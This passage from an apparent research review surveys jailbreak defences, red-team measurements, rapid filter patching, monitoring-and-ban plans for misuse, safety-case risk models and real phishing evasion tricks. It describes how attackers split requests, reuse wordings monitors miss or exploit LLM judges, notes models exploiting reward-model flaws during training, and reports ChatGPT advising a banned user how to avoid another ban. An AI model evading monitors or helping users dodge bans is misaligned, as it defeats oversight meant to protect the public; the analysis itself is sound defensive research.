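Miah and colleagues used the measure to test a defence that makes a model reason about the whole conversation before each reply. The model looks for signs of manipulation, compares an innocent and a hostile explanation of the user's aims, and decides whether to help. Across seven attacks that spread a request over several turns, the defence cut the average success rate against a small Llama model from 74.9% to 14.5%. It raised the cost per success by a factor of 3.1 to 122, depending on the attack.

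The factor of 122 comes from an attack whose success rate fell from 86.7% to 1.7%, which is only two successes in 120 requests. A third success would have lowered the factor to about 80. The unit of effort, such as turns or attempts, also differs between attacks, so the factors cannot be converted into money. None of the seven attackers had adapted to the defence.

The same measure changes how to interpret Anthropic's figures for the time it takes to find a jailbreak. In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, participants found four jailbreaks that got answers to all the questions despite the earlier pair of classifiers, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The only such jailbreak against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The five high-risk jailbreaks against the cascade of two classifiers took an average of 33 hours, and the only high-risk jailbreak against the version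 with a probe took 30 hours.

These figures include only the time of people who succeeded. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system and found one high-risk jailbreak, so the total effort per success was 1,736 hours rather than 30. At a hypothetical wage of $50 an hour, that raises the cost from $1,500 to about $87,000. The higher figure is a better estimate for an attacker of average skill who does not know in advance whether an attempt will work. An expert may need far less time, and both estimates are very uncertain because they are based on one success.

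Comparisons with FAR.AI's prices must also account for different definitions of a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak that took 30 hours got answers to at least six of eight questions, or 75%, which is the share FAR.AI requires. Anthropic did not count it as universal because it did not get answers to all eight. The two organisations used different questions and graders, so the jailbreak might not have passed FAR.AI's test, but the choice of threshold alone can change whether testers report a universal jailbreak.

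### Patching a filter after the first attacks

A developer can also accept that some jailbreaks will work at first and try to make them useless soon afterwards. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this idea:

1. Monitor the model's answers and identify a successful jailbreak after the event.
2. Have a language model write many similar jailbreaks that use the same strategy for other harmful requests.
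3. Retrain the input filter on these examples together with harmless prompts.
4. Set the filter's threshold so that it refuses about as many harmless requests as before.

The researchers generated 1,000 examples for each of six attack strategies and tested the updated filter with three models from 2023 and 2024. After the filter's developers had seen one successful example of each strategy, new attacks of the same kind succeeded 99.6% less often. Modified versions that the developers had not seen, such as those using a different code to hide the request, succeeded 93.6% less often. Generating more examples helped much more than using a more capable model to write them.

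For example, a jailbreak that worked 60% of the time would work about 0.2% of the time after the update, and a modified version would work 4% of the time. An attacker who kept making new modifications, each with an independent 4% chance of working, would need about 25 attempts on average to succeed. That could deter someone who wanted to sell a reusable jailbreak, but it might not deter someone with an automated search. Peng and colleagues chose the modifications in advance, so they did not test an attacker who adapted to the updated filter.

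Rapid response also depends on noticing the first successful jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assume that a slower or more computationally intensive check can identify harmful answers after the user has received them. An attacker who disguises the answers may avoid that check, and one who keeps a jailbreak secret and uses it sparingly gives the developer few examples to find. The method also offers little protection against someone who needs to succeed only once.

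### The problem of measuring progress

In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that research on attacks against language models is making no real progress, because its problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those of image classification. Carlini and Tramèr co-wrote both this paper and Nasr's study, so the two are not independent assessments. Rando and Carlini work at Anthropic.

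Success is harder to define for a jailbreak than for an attack on an image classifier. An image attack succeeds if the classifier gives a wrong label and the change to the image stays within the perturbation bound. A jailbreak succeeds if the model's answer is "harmful", a word with no formal definition, and there is no limit on what the attacker may write. Because any prompt is allowed, a user could paste in dangerous text and ask the model to repeat it, which would produce a harmful answer but reveal nothing about the model's safeguards.

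Without a precise goal, researchers also lack a good loss function to guide an automated search for attacks. Text makes the search harder because words, unlike the brightness of a pixel, cannot be changed gradually. Rando and colleagues point out that people still find better attacks than automated methods do, so developers cannot generate the worst attacks and train against them, as adversarial training does for images. Developers also cannot prove that a defence works for every input within a bound, because the inputs have no such bound.

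Evaluations usually use another language model as the judge, and attackers or defenders can exploit its mistakes. In one of Nasr's tests, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, a trick unrelated to the defence. A defence whose filter resembles the judge can get an excellent score by blocking exactly the answers that the judge would count as successful attacks. Human judges without specialist knowledge often cannot tell whether dangerous instructions would work. Companies also change their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

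Rando and colleagues discuss four opposing views. Some researchers think the problems look harder only because the field has moved from artificial tasks to real security. Rando and colleagues agree that real attacks are worth studying, but argue that a field that cannot solve small, precisely defined problems has little hope of solving larger, vaguer ones. Others think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a model must not give certain answers in any context, whereas a classifier has to give each label in the right cases. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions.

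A third view is that layers of imperfect safeguards may reduce the chance of failure enough. Rando and colleagues agree that such systems have protected users, but object that complicated and secret systems are hard for outsiders to examine. Anthropic published its method and test results, which partly answers this objection, but withheld some details for security reasons.

The last view is that newer models are already harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but see hardly any improvement against the strongest ones. FAR.AI's results support their point about typical attacks, since the best models resisted 1,500 combinations, including hundreds that worked on competitors' models. Their claim about the strongest attacks is harder to test, because a universal jailbreak that takes experts and automated tools a great deal of effort is a complete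 failure if safeguards are judged by the worst case, but a large improvement if they are judged by the effort needed to break them.

Rando and colleagues recommend that each paper state whether it studies a real security risk or a scientific question. For scientific work, they favour problems with clear limits, even artificial ones. For example, researchers could allow an attacker to add only a fixed-length prefix to a request. This would give competing defences a common test, as the perturbation bound does for images.

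## Models and arguments about monitoring, bans and deterrence

Red-team tests measure how hard it is to get a forbidden answer out of a model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also close the account of a person who asks for one, or report them to the police. Red teams don't face these penalties, so the case for using them rests mainly on calculations and arguments.

### A plan that does without robust models

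Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* describes how a company could prevent catastrophes even if skilled attackers can still jailbreak its models. Ryan Greenblatt wrote most of it, with contributions from Buck Shlegeris, and published it in January 2024. Their main example is a small group of people who want to build a biological weapon but lack the expertise. They assume that such a group would need the equivalent of many hours of expert advice, which means hundreds or even thousands of queries. The company would do the following:

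1. Leave biology data, especially on virology and synthetic biology, out of the main model's training, and train a separate model for users who need it.
2. Check the passport or similar identification of everyone who wants to use the biology model. This makes second accounts hard to get and allows the police to find a user later.
3. Run several monitoring models on the queries and answers, looking for attempted jailbreaks as well as questions about weapons.
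4. Have experts read the queries that the monitors rate as most suspicious, perhaps 1% of the total, along with a few at random.
5. Permanently ban anyone who seeks help with a weapon, refer the case to the FBI and consider a lawsuit. Ban people who try to jailbreak the model too.

The monitors would differ in their underlying models and training data, and some would see only the question, only the answer or a paraphrase. Hiding part of the exchange makes it harder for an attacker to fool every monitor at once, but also makes each monitor less effective. None of the models would need to be more robust than GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were leading models in 2023.

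The plan fails against someone who can reliably jailbreak both the biology model and all the monitors. Greenblatt and Shlegeris hope this will be very hard, because an attacker would get few chances to practise. The automated search that Nasr and colleagues used against language-model defences could send up to 800 queries per target and use each result to refine the next attempt. A user who tried such a search under the plan would probably lose the account early and might face prosecution.

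### Catching one query in twenty

The monitors would not have to be very reliable, because one confirmed query is enough to remove a user. If they catch each harmful query with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of catching a user who sends n of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In Greenblatt and Shlegeris's example, the monitors catch 5% of harmful queries and the user needs 100 answers. The chance of missing all 100 queries is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the company has a 99.4% chance of catching the user. It would catch half of such users by their 14th query. The table shows how the result changes with the number of queries and the quality of the monitors. The last column assumes that one attacker in ten has a method that evades every check.

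| Harmful queries needed | Monitors catch 5% | Monitors catch 1% | Monitors catch 5%, but one attacker in ten evades every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 36% |
| 30 | 79% | 26% | 71% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 63% | 89.5% |
| 500 | Almost 100% | 99.3% | 90% |

The formula counts a user as caught as soon as a monitor flags a query, but an expert still has to read the query and recognise the danger. If the user can send 50 more queries in the meantime, only a flag on one of the first 50 comes early enough to stop the project, and the chance of stopping it falls to 92%. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest pausing accounts with many flagged queries until somebody has read those queries.

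The example also assumes a false positive rate of 0.1%, so experts review 1,000 of every million harmless queries. If one attacker's 100 queries arrive among that million, about five of the 1,005 flagged queries are harmful. If each review takes an expert ten minutes and costs $10 (invented figures), the reviews add about one cent to the cost of each query. Without monitors, experts would have to read 50,000 randomly chosen queries per million to see 5% of the harmful ones.

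A 99.4% chance of catching each attacker may not be enough if many people try. With 200 attackers, about one escapes on average, and the chance that at least one escapes is 70%. Greenblatt and Shlegeris raise this objection themselves. They suggest requiring the company to shut down the biology model or make its monitoring much more reliable if more than three FBI investigations into such attempts are open. If attackers come one after another and no investigation closes, this rule takes effect once the company has caught four of them. The chance that somebody has succeeded by then is about 2.3%.

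These results depend heavily on the assumption that each query carries a separate risk of being caught. An attacker who has found a wording that the monitors miss can reuse it, probably with success. If there is a 10% chance that an attacker has a method that evades every check, the chance of catching that attacker cannot exceed 90%, however many queries he sends. About 21 of 200 attackers would then succeed. The limit on investigations also becomes less useful, because unnoticed attackers do not trigger investigations. The chance that at least one attacker succeeds before the company has caught four rises from 2.3% to 36%.

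An average detection rate does not show whether repeated attempts raise an attacker's risk of being caught. Monitors that catch 5% of harmful queries might give every attacker a 5% chance of being caught on each query. They might also catch 5% of attackers on their first query and never catch the rest, in which case sending 100 queries is no riskier than sending one. Experimental evidence is mixed. Images made to evade one detector often evaded others, but the two parts of Anthropic's newest jailbreak filter tended to make different mistakes.

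Greenblatt and Shlegeris propose to test the system with several red teams that include experts in both biology and language models. The teams would know the general design and could practise on a replica made from open models. The system passes if a team that sends about 50 varied harmful queries is very likely to be caught. A few teams could expose a bad system, but it would take many to confirm the calculation. If the company caught 29 teams out of 29, it could be 95% confident that fewer than one such team in ten would escape. To show that fewer than 0.6% would escape, it would have to catch about 500 teams without missing one.

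The plan for hacking is looser. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so Greenblatt and Shlegeris expect AI to increase the damage mainly by making hacking cheaper. They suggest that a company might keep the damage below $100 million by limiting harmful queries to fewer than 100,000. However, the company could not easily remove hacking skills from its main model, and it might not be able to check every customer's identity.

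Bans achieve little without identity checks. Monitors that catch 5% of harmful queries would lead to about 5,000 bans per 100,000 harmful queries. Phone-verified accounts cost about 15 cents each in 2013 and 2014, and at that price an attacker could replace all 5,000 for about $750. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest that the company estimate the total number of harmful queries and introduce identity checks if the likely damage becomes too great.

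### What weak monitors cost

Greenblatt first described the plan in December 2023, in reply to an essay by Aidan O'Gara that called for more research on robustness. O'Gara liked the plan but pointed out that its monitors are also models that attackers can fool. If a company cannot trust the monitors to clear harmless queries, it has to pay people to read more of the queries.

O'Gara estimated the cost of having people read every query. A ChatGPT subscriber paying $20 a month might send 300 queries a month, or ten a day. At 15 seconds each, reading them would take 1.25 hours and cost $6.25 a month at a wage of $5 an hour, or $18.75 at $15. For Google Search, O'Gara assumed one cent for each of about three trillion searches a year, for a total of $30 billion, roughly two-thirds of the estimated profit from search. A company could afford this, but its investors would probably object. Monitors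 that reliably cleared 99% of queries would cut the cost by 99%, but O'Gara noted that attacks on detection systems often succeed 50% to 100% of the time.

Greenblatt replied that those attackers had probably been able to practise on the detector, which bans would prevent, and that catching 5% of harmful queries would be enough. O'Gara accepted that Claude 2 could probably already catch that many and that nobody had tested the effect of bans, but said that attacks might improve, especially on models that accept images, until they evaded the monitors more than 95% of the time. Greenblatt answered that some of the monitors could check only the text of the model's answer.

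By the end, the two agreed that simple monitoring might work fairly well and that better robustness would make it cheaper.

The saving could be large. If each review costs $10, an invented price, then reading 0.1% of a subscriber's 300 monthly queries means an average of 0.3 reviews and costs $3 a month. If better attacks forced the company to flag 1% of harmless queries to keep catching 5% of harmful ones, the cost would rise to $30 a month, more than the subscription. If the company instead kept flagging 0.1% of harmless queries and caught only 0.5% of harmful ones, its chance of catching someone who sends 100 harmful queries would fall to 39%.

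### When the attacker is another model

Adam Gleave and colleagues at FAR.AI gave a different reason to work on robustness in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Developers often use one model to train or check another. For example, they may train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the main model to get higher scores from it. If the reward model makes mistakes that the main model can exploit, training may teach the main model to exploit them instead of giving better answers.

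Highly capable systems can still have such weaknesses. Gleave and colleagues trained a program that won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the Go-playing system KataGo. Training the program took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

Bans and prosecution do not help when the attacker is the main model during training, because training gives it a huge number of attempts, reinforces whatever raises its score and never shuts it out. A check that the developer runs only once, after training, is harder to exploit because the model cannot learn from the result. But Gleave and colleagues expect developers to be reluctant to abandon an expensive model that fails the check. Each time developers adjust the model and test it again, it gets another chance to pass by exploiting a flaw in the check.

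Gleave and colleagues estimate a 20% chance that robustness will be solved before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that it will be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it will never be solved. They therefore favour training methods that still work when the helper models have weaknesses. This argument is compatible with the calculation for human attackers, since Greenblatt and Shlegeris deliberately left out AI systems with harmful aims of their own. In the comments on the LessWrong version of their post, Greenblatt agreed that similar monitoring could help with such systems once they are in use, because complex tasks produce many intermediate outputs that monitors can inspect.

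### From hours of red-teaming to an estimate of risk

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a hypothetical company could measure the effort needed to evade its safeguards and use the result to estimate risk. The example covers novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

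Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a malicious user would need to ask. Red team members try to get answers, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an unprotected model's). For each member, the company plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading the safeguards. It then combines and extrapolates these curves to estimate E(r), the time needed to get r requests past the safeguards.

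The company tests bans separately, because repeatedly locking out its testers would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks. It tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds a penalty to their time. A second red team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods the team cannot try. If a tester fulfils 20 requests in 40 hours but would have lost five accounts, each of which takes ten hours to replace, the curve shows 90 hours for 20 requests.

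To estimate the risk, the company combines the chance of success with the time that attackers are willing to spend:

R = a·D·∫ p(t)·f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds, and f(t) is the distribution of the time that attackers will spend before giving up. The company calculates R with no assistant, with an unprotected assistant and with a protected one. It finds the success curve for the protected assistant by shifting the unprotected one:

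p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

where Q is the number of requests an attacker makes per unit of time. An attacker with an unprotected assistant reaches request r after a time of r/Q. Safeguards add E(r) to this, so some attackers give up before they get that far. The assistant's "uplift" is the difference between the risk with the protected assistant and the risk with none.

In this invented example, someone must spend three months evading safeguards for every month of work they do with the assistant. In four months, they therefore get only as far as they would in one month with an unprotected assistant.

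| Time attackers will spend | Share of attackers | Success with no assistant | Success with an unprotected assistant | Success with a protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 4 months | 30% | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 12 months | 10% | 2% | 20% | 3% |
| Average | | 0.35% | 4.1% | 0.6% |

With ten attempts a year, the unprotected assistant adds 0.375 successful attacks a year. The protected one adds 0.025, or one in 40 years.

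Only part of this calculation comes from measurement:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Time needed to evade the safeguards | Red-team measurements, extrapolated |
| Time lost through bans | Separate red-team measurements, with expert adjustments |
| Success with an unprotected assistant, and requests per day | Expert estimates based on tests of the model's abilities |
| Success with no assistant | Expert judgement |
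| Attempts per year, and damage from each success | Expert judgement |
| Time that attackers are willing to spend | Expert judgement |

The risk is proportional to the number of attempts and the damage, so a tenfold error in either changes the result tenfold. The result also depends on how long attackers are willing to keep trying. If 20% of attackers in the example would spend a year and only 50% would stop after a month, the protected assistant would add 40% more risk, even with the same red-team results. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none.

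The model does not include deterrence. It assumes a fixed number of attempts per year and counts a ban only as lost time. The prospect of prison has no effect on the estimate, even though the hypothetical company reports serious cases to the authorities. This makes the estimate more cautious if penalties discourage some attackers, but the model cannot show how much prosecution helps.

Clymer and colleagues also consider what happens if somebody publishes a jailbreak that makes the safeguards useless. In a simulation with example figures, the risk took three months to pass the company's limit, because attackers still needed time to complete their projects. The company keeps its red team working after release and promises to correct any dangerous weakness within a month, by restricting access if necessary. A month would be fast enough in the simulation, but too slow for a harm that someone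 could cause within days.

### Harms that need only a few answers

The repeated-query calculation and the safety case both concern long projects. Greenblatt and Shlegeris acknowledge that an attacker might need only one to 30 exceptionally good answers, for instance if a model supplied much better ideas than the attacker could find elsewhere. They doubt that such ideas would help much with biological weapons, but recognise that their argument may depend on that judgement. To keep the chance of catching an attacker at 99.4%, the monitors would have to catch 16% of harmful queries if 30 answers were enough, and 40% if ten were.

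One commenter on the LessWrong version expected the problem to grow once models surpassed human experts. A handful of answers could then be dangerous, and governments, which can now hire human experts instead, would have a reason to attack the model. Greenblatt agreed, but thought that AI might already have transformed the world by then. He worried about one exception, a specialised system for designing drugs, viruses or proteins, for which a person might have to screen every request. Clymer and colleagues likewise say that their safety case is hard to make for harms that need few requests, and they leave fast-moving harms as an open problem.

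### Open models and weaker providers

A company cannot monitor or ban people who run a model on their own computers. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, point out that users of an openly released model can remove its safeguards and that the developer cannot undo the release. Greenblatt and Shlegeris accept that their plan does not help with open models. They recommend against releasing any that would make biological weapons substantially easier to build, at least until defences against such weapons are strong enough.

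Another commenter, who tested models for such risks, called open models "the hard part" and feared that existing ones were already dangerous. Greenblatt thought the open models of early 2024 were unlikely to have changed the difficulty of building a weapon by more than a factor of four. Both views were guesses, so Greenblatt suggested an experiment in which biology students would carry out research projects with or without a language model and experts would compare the results.

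Open models also complicate the idea of uplift. If somebody released an open model as capable as the unprotected assistant in the example, the expected number of successful attacks without the company's assistant would rise from 0.035 to 0.41 a year, and the assistant would no longer add anything, with or without safeguards. The company could truthfully report no uplift even though the world had become much more dangerous. Other defences would then matter more, such as protecting important infrastructure, which Clymer and colleagues model as reducing the damage from attacks or their chance of success.

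Attackers can also move to a company with weaker safeguards, and FAR.AI's estimates of the price of a jailbreak varied greatly between companies. Honest customers may move too. A third commenter imagined a biology student working on vaccines who keeps triggering the alarm and would pay more for a competitor less likely to ban people. Companies would then have an incentive to be less careful.

This objection is stronger against voluntary action by one company than against common rules. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that governments may need to require controlled access to the most dangerous systems. Competitors under the same rules could not then attract customers by dropping the controls, though providers in countries without such rules still could. Attackers also gain little by moving to a provider with weaker controls if its model is much less capable.

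### Privacy and wrongful suspicion

Under the plan, strangers read some private conversations, and the company can link each conversation to a passport. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest removing some personal details before review, but they mainly want users to understand that queries to powerful models, like e-mails to a contractor, are not private. Keeping biology in a separate model would limit the strictest checks to the people who need that model. Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer measures that act after misuse, such as punishment, because these interfere less with honest users. They accept broader restrictions where the possible harm is severe enough.

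Some companies already use parts of the plan. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that some users must show a government-issued photo ID and may also have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, stores the images, and Anthropic can view them when needed, such as to review an appeal. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that the requirement applies to a small group of flagged accounts, and that users had previously criticised Persona's data retention rules. Checking only flagged accounts protects more people's privacy than checking every account, but it does less to stop a banned user from opening another account.

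Governments can also ask for the records. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 requests for the content of users' data, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests.

Repeated checks make honest users, as well as attackers, more likely to be flagged. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless queries has a 63% chance of triggering at least one flag, if the flags are independent. The reviewer must then recognise the query as harmless to avoid a wrongful ban. If reviewers mistook one in 100 of these flagged queries for misuse, they would make about ten wrongful decisions per million harmless queries. Vaccine researchers would probably face more than their share of these errors, because their questions resemble an attacker's. Greenblatt and Shlegeris would also consider banning a banned user's close associates, at least temporarily, which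 could punish people who had done nothing wrong.

Users can struggle to find out why they lost access. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that several holders of Russian passports, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said they lost their Claude accounts after identity checks. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. It lets banned users appeal, which can correct mistakes, but users still lose time.

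A provider that knows too little about its users can also hurt honest ones. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the company disabled them for all customers. With reliable nationality checks, it might have cut off fewer people. The government has since lifted the controls, as ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* reports.

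Reviewers can also do too little. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* describes a system in which software flags conversations about harming others, and human reviewers can inform the police if they see an imminent threat. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a user over conversations about gun violence but did not inform the police, because it judged that the case did not meet its standard for doing so. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. ChatGPT had advised the user on how to avoid another ban, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026).

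Nobody has established that a report to the police would have prevented the killings. 정 (2026), *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, a Korean legal column on the case, says that under Korean law companies risk accusations of negligence if they stay silent and of violating privacy if they report. With a lower standard for reporting, companies would report more people to the police, both dangerous and innocent.

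## What is known about real attackers and deployed defences

Researchers set rules for their experimental attacks that make success easy to measure, but people who attack deployed systems for money can use any method that works. Most of the recorded methods are much simpler than a gradient search. The record is incomplete because it includes only attacks that someone noticed and was willing to describe.

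### What attackers are free to change

Gilmer and colleagues asked in 2018 whether the usual rules of these experiments matched any real attack. In more than fifty papers on defences, the simulated attacker receives a random input, usually an image, and may change it only within a small perturbation bound. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service whose attackers would have to work this way, and could not find a convincing one. They sorted attackers by what they can submit:

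| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A change that nobody can notice, to an input the attacker did not choose | No convincing example |
| Any change that preserves the content | Posting a compromising photograph of a particular person despite a filter |
| Anything that does not look suspicious | Walking past guards and a face-recognition camera in disguise |
| Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam that still advertises something, or malware that still runs |
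| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Many papers justified studying small changes with the example of a stop sign that an attacker alters slightly so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also fall over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones. Malware authors have even less reason to keep their changes small, and the more sophisticated ones already encrypt their programs and vary the code that decrypts them.

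Subtlety can still help an attacker, for instance by delaying discovery or making the attack easier to deny. But an attacker who cannot manage a subtle change usually has other ways to succeed, and robustness to small changes alone does not prevent those.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports that many researchers think security tests should assume the worst case, because nobody can rule out that capable attackers will target machine-learning models in future. An attacker who is free to make large changes can also make small ones. A model that fails against small changes is therefore unsafe against anyone with the skill to find them, though withstanding them doesn't guarantee that a model is safe.

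In 2026, Zhang and colleagues answered Gilmer's challenge more directly. They misled commercial vision-language models with altered pictures and described attacks that work only if nobody notices the change. People now ask such models to check news photographs and compare products. If a picture looks normal to the user but the model identifies it as something else, the model answers accordingly and the user has no reason to doubt the answer, whereas a visible alteration could warn them. In one demonstration, a model received an altered picture of a drug that causes birth defects and replied that the drug was generally safe to take during pregnancy.

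Even an attacker with complete control over what a model perceives cannot always make it confirm a false claim. When Zhang and colleagues tried to get the chatbot Grok to confirm a false report that a famous businessman had died, it refused because it found no other evidence. They then altered a picture of a headline about an unnamed billionaire's death so that Grok perceived a photograph of the businessman, and asked who it was. Grok gave his name, which spread the rumour when people read it next to the headline.

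Zhang and colleagues accept that adversarial images had mostly been a curiosity before their work. Their examples are demonstrations, not criminal attacks, but they still weaken Gilmer's argument, which relied on the lack of a convincing case. They also suggest that a harmless weakness can become dangerous when people use models in new ways.

### Crude tricks against a phishing detector

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for real uses of adversarial examples. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures as of August 2022. The keyword "evasion" produced two results and "adversarial machine learning" produced six. A keyword search can miss reports that describe attacks in other words, so they also examined the logs of a commercial system for detecting phishing pages, which imitate well-known websites to steal passwords.

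The system uses several image classifiers to examine a page's logos, layout and forms, and calculates a confidence score for whether the page is phishing. Human analysts check the pages with uncertain scores. In July 2022 the system processed hundreds of thousands of pages, and 9,174 of them went to the analysts. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 screenshots of these pages, stopping when they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The others had uncertain scores for ordinary reasons, such as a company's new logo.

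| Trick | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping or repeated forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The numbers add up to 147 because some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used blurring and similar distortions for decades against programs that read text in images. None of the tricks requires a gradient, but Apruzzese and colleagues could not rule out that some attackers had used one, because a finished image rarely shows how the attacker made it. They could be certain only by asking the attackers.

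The study's sample contains only pages about which the system was uncertain. A skilled attacker would try to make the system confidently accept a page, and such a page would never reach the analysts. The study is therefore good evidence that attackers use simple tricks with some success, but much weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks are rare.

Cost is another reason to expect attackers to use simple methods. If blurring a logo is enough, a gradient search raises the attacker's cost C without adding much to the success rate s. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argued that finding an adversarial example costs criminals less than building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no common feature for a defender to recognise.

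### Fooling the detector and the victim

A phishing page that gets past the detector still has to deceive a person. For *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) obtained screenshots of real phishing pages that a security company's detector had not been confident enough to block. Most were so crude that they would probably have made people suspicious. The researchers showed crude and well-made examples to 126 people without telling them the study was about phishing. Some of the well-made pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, but most participants easily recognised some of the others.

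Warning study participants about phishing matters because people who expect it are less likely to fall for it. Draganovic and colleagues reviewed 17 earlier user studies and found that most had warned their participants. None had used pages that evaded a machine-learning detector in commercial use, so those studies could not show how much harm such a detector's mistakes cause.

A phishing page's success rate is the chance that it evades the detector multiplied by the chance that it deceives someone who then sees it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a faithful copy of a bank's login page evades the detector 5% of the time and deceives 60% of the people who see it, while a version without the logo evades the detector 50% of the time but deceives only 5% of people. The faithful copy succeeds 3% of the time and the version without the logo 2.5%. Removing the logo makes evasion ten times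 as likely but slightly lowers the overall success rate, so a detector that is easy to evade can still be useful if the changes needed to evade it make the page less convincing.

Draganovic and colleagues recommend that companies concentrate on the phishing pages that deceive both the detector and people. A standard robustness score counts every misclassified page equally, whether or not it deceives people.

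### Several layers and little feedback

Laboratory attacks usually face a single classifier that reports its decision at once. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom works at Meta, describe a very different arrangement for stopping spam on Facebook. It has four layers:

1. The first looks for signs that a program and not a person is acting. This stops attackers who query the system repeatedly in a short time.
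2. The second checks whether the account is fake or stolen.
3. The third looks for unusual behaviour, such as posting too fast or contacting people in an abnormal pattern.
4. The fourth examines the content, for instance with a classifier that recognises nudity. Most research papers attack only this layer.

An attacker has to get past all four layers, and when an attempt fails, the attacker does not know which layer stopped it. Facebook may remove the post, ban the account, show a CAPTCHA or wait to see what happens. It may also limit how many actions a slightly suspicious account can take, without telling the user. Black-box attacks that learn from each answer would therefore get much less information. Apruzzese and colleagues explain why such attacks should be harder, but they do not measure the effect or report how much spam gets through.

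Few experiments reproduce these conditions. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 88 papers on attacks on machine learning and defences against them that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these papers, only 20% ran experiments on real machine-learning systems, 63% used images, and 27% did not mention costs.

They also studied a 2021 contest that shows why a count of queries is a poor measure of cost. Contestants had to alter the code of ten phishing pages, without changing how the pages looked, so that seven detectors would accept them. They could submit as often as they liked, and each detector returned a probability. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. The rules ranked teams with equal scores by the number of queries:

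| Place | Queries | What is known about the effort |
|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | Two people, who finished on day 42 |
| Second | 343 | Not published |
| Third | 608 | One person, who finished on day 12 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | Mostly automated, probably with little human work |

The winners had planned an attack with many queries, but changed their minds when they saw how few the leading team had used. They also waited to see how the other teams did, so they did less than 42 days of work. They still replaced queries with expert labour. At Google's former price of $1.50 per thousand queries, the fourth team's extra 9,662 queries would have cost about $14.50. No criminal would do days of expert work to save that much. A detector that banned users after a few hundred queries would change this comparison, because only the automated method would then need new accounts.

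### What practitioners report

People who build or protect machine-learning systems also report few attacks in surveys. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 28 organisations, most of them in fields such as security, health and government. Of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer, only three said they secured their machine-learning systems. Ten organisations said poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data, would harm them most, and two chose adversarial examples. One security analyst was more worried about targeted phishing and ordinary malware, and called attacks on machine learning "futuristic".

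Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether they had ever experienced a "circumvention" of an AI system. Twenty-four said yes, but their descriptions included many other problems:

| What they described | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Inputs that made a model err | 3 |
| Poisoning of training data | 2 |
| Data breaches, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
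| Other attacks unrelated to machine learning | 4 |
| Too little detail to tell | 9 |

Two of the three reports of evasion concerned self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In the third, job seekers flooded a recruitment system to improve their chances. So only one of 139 practitioners described clearly deliberate evasion.

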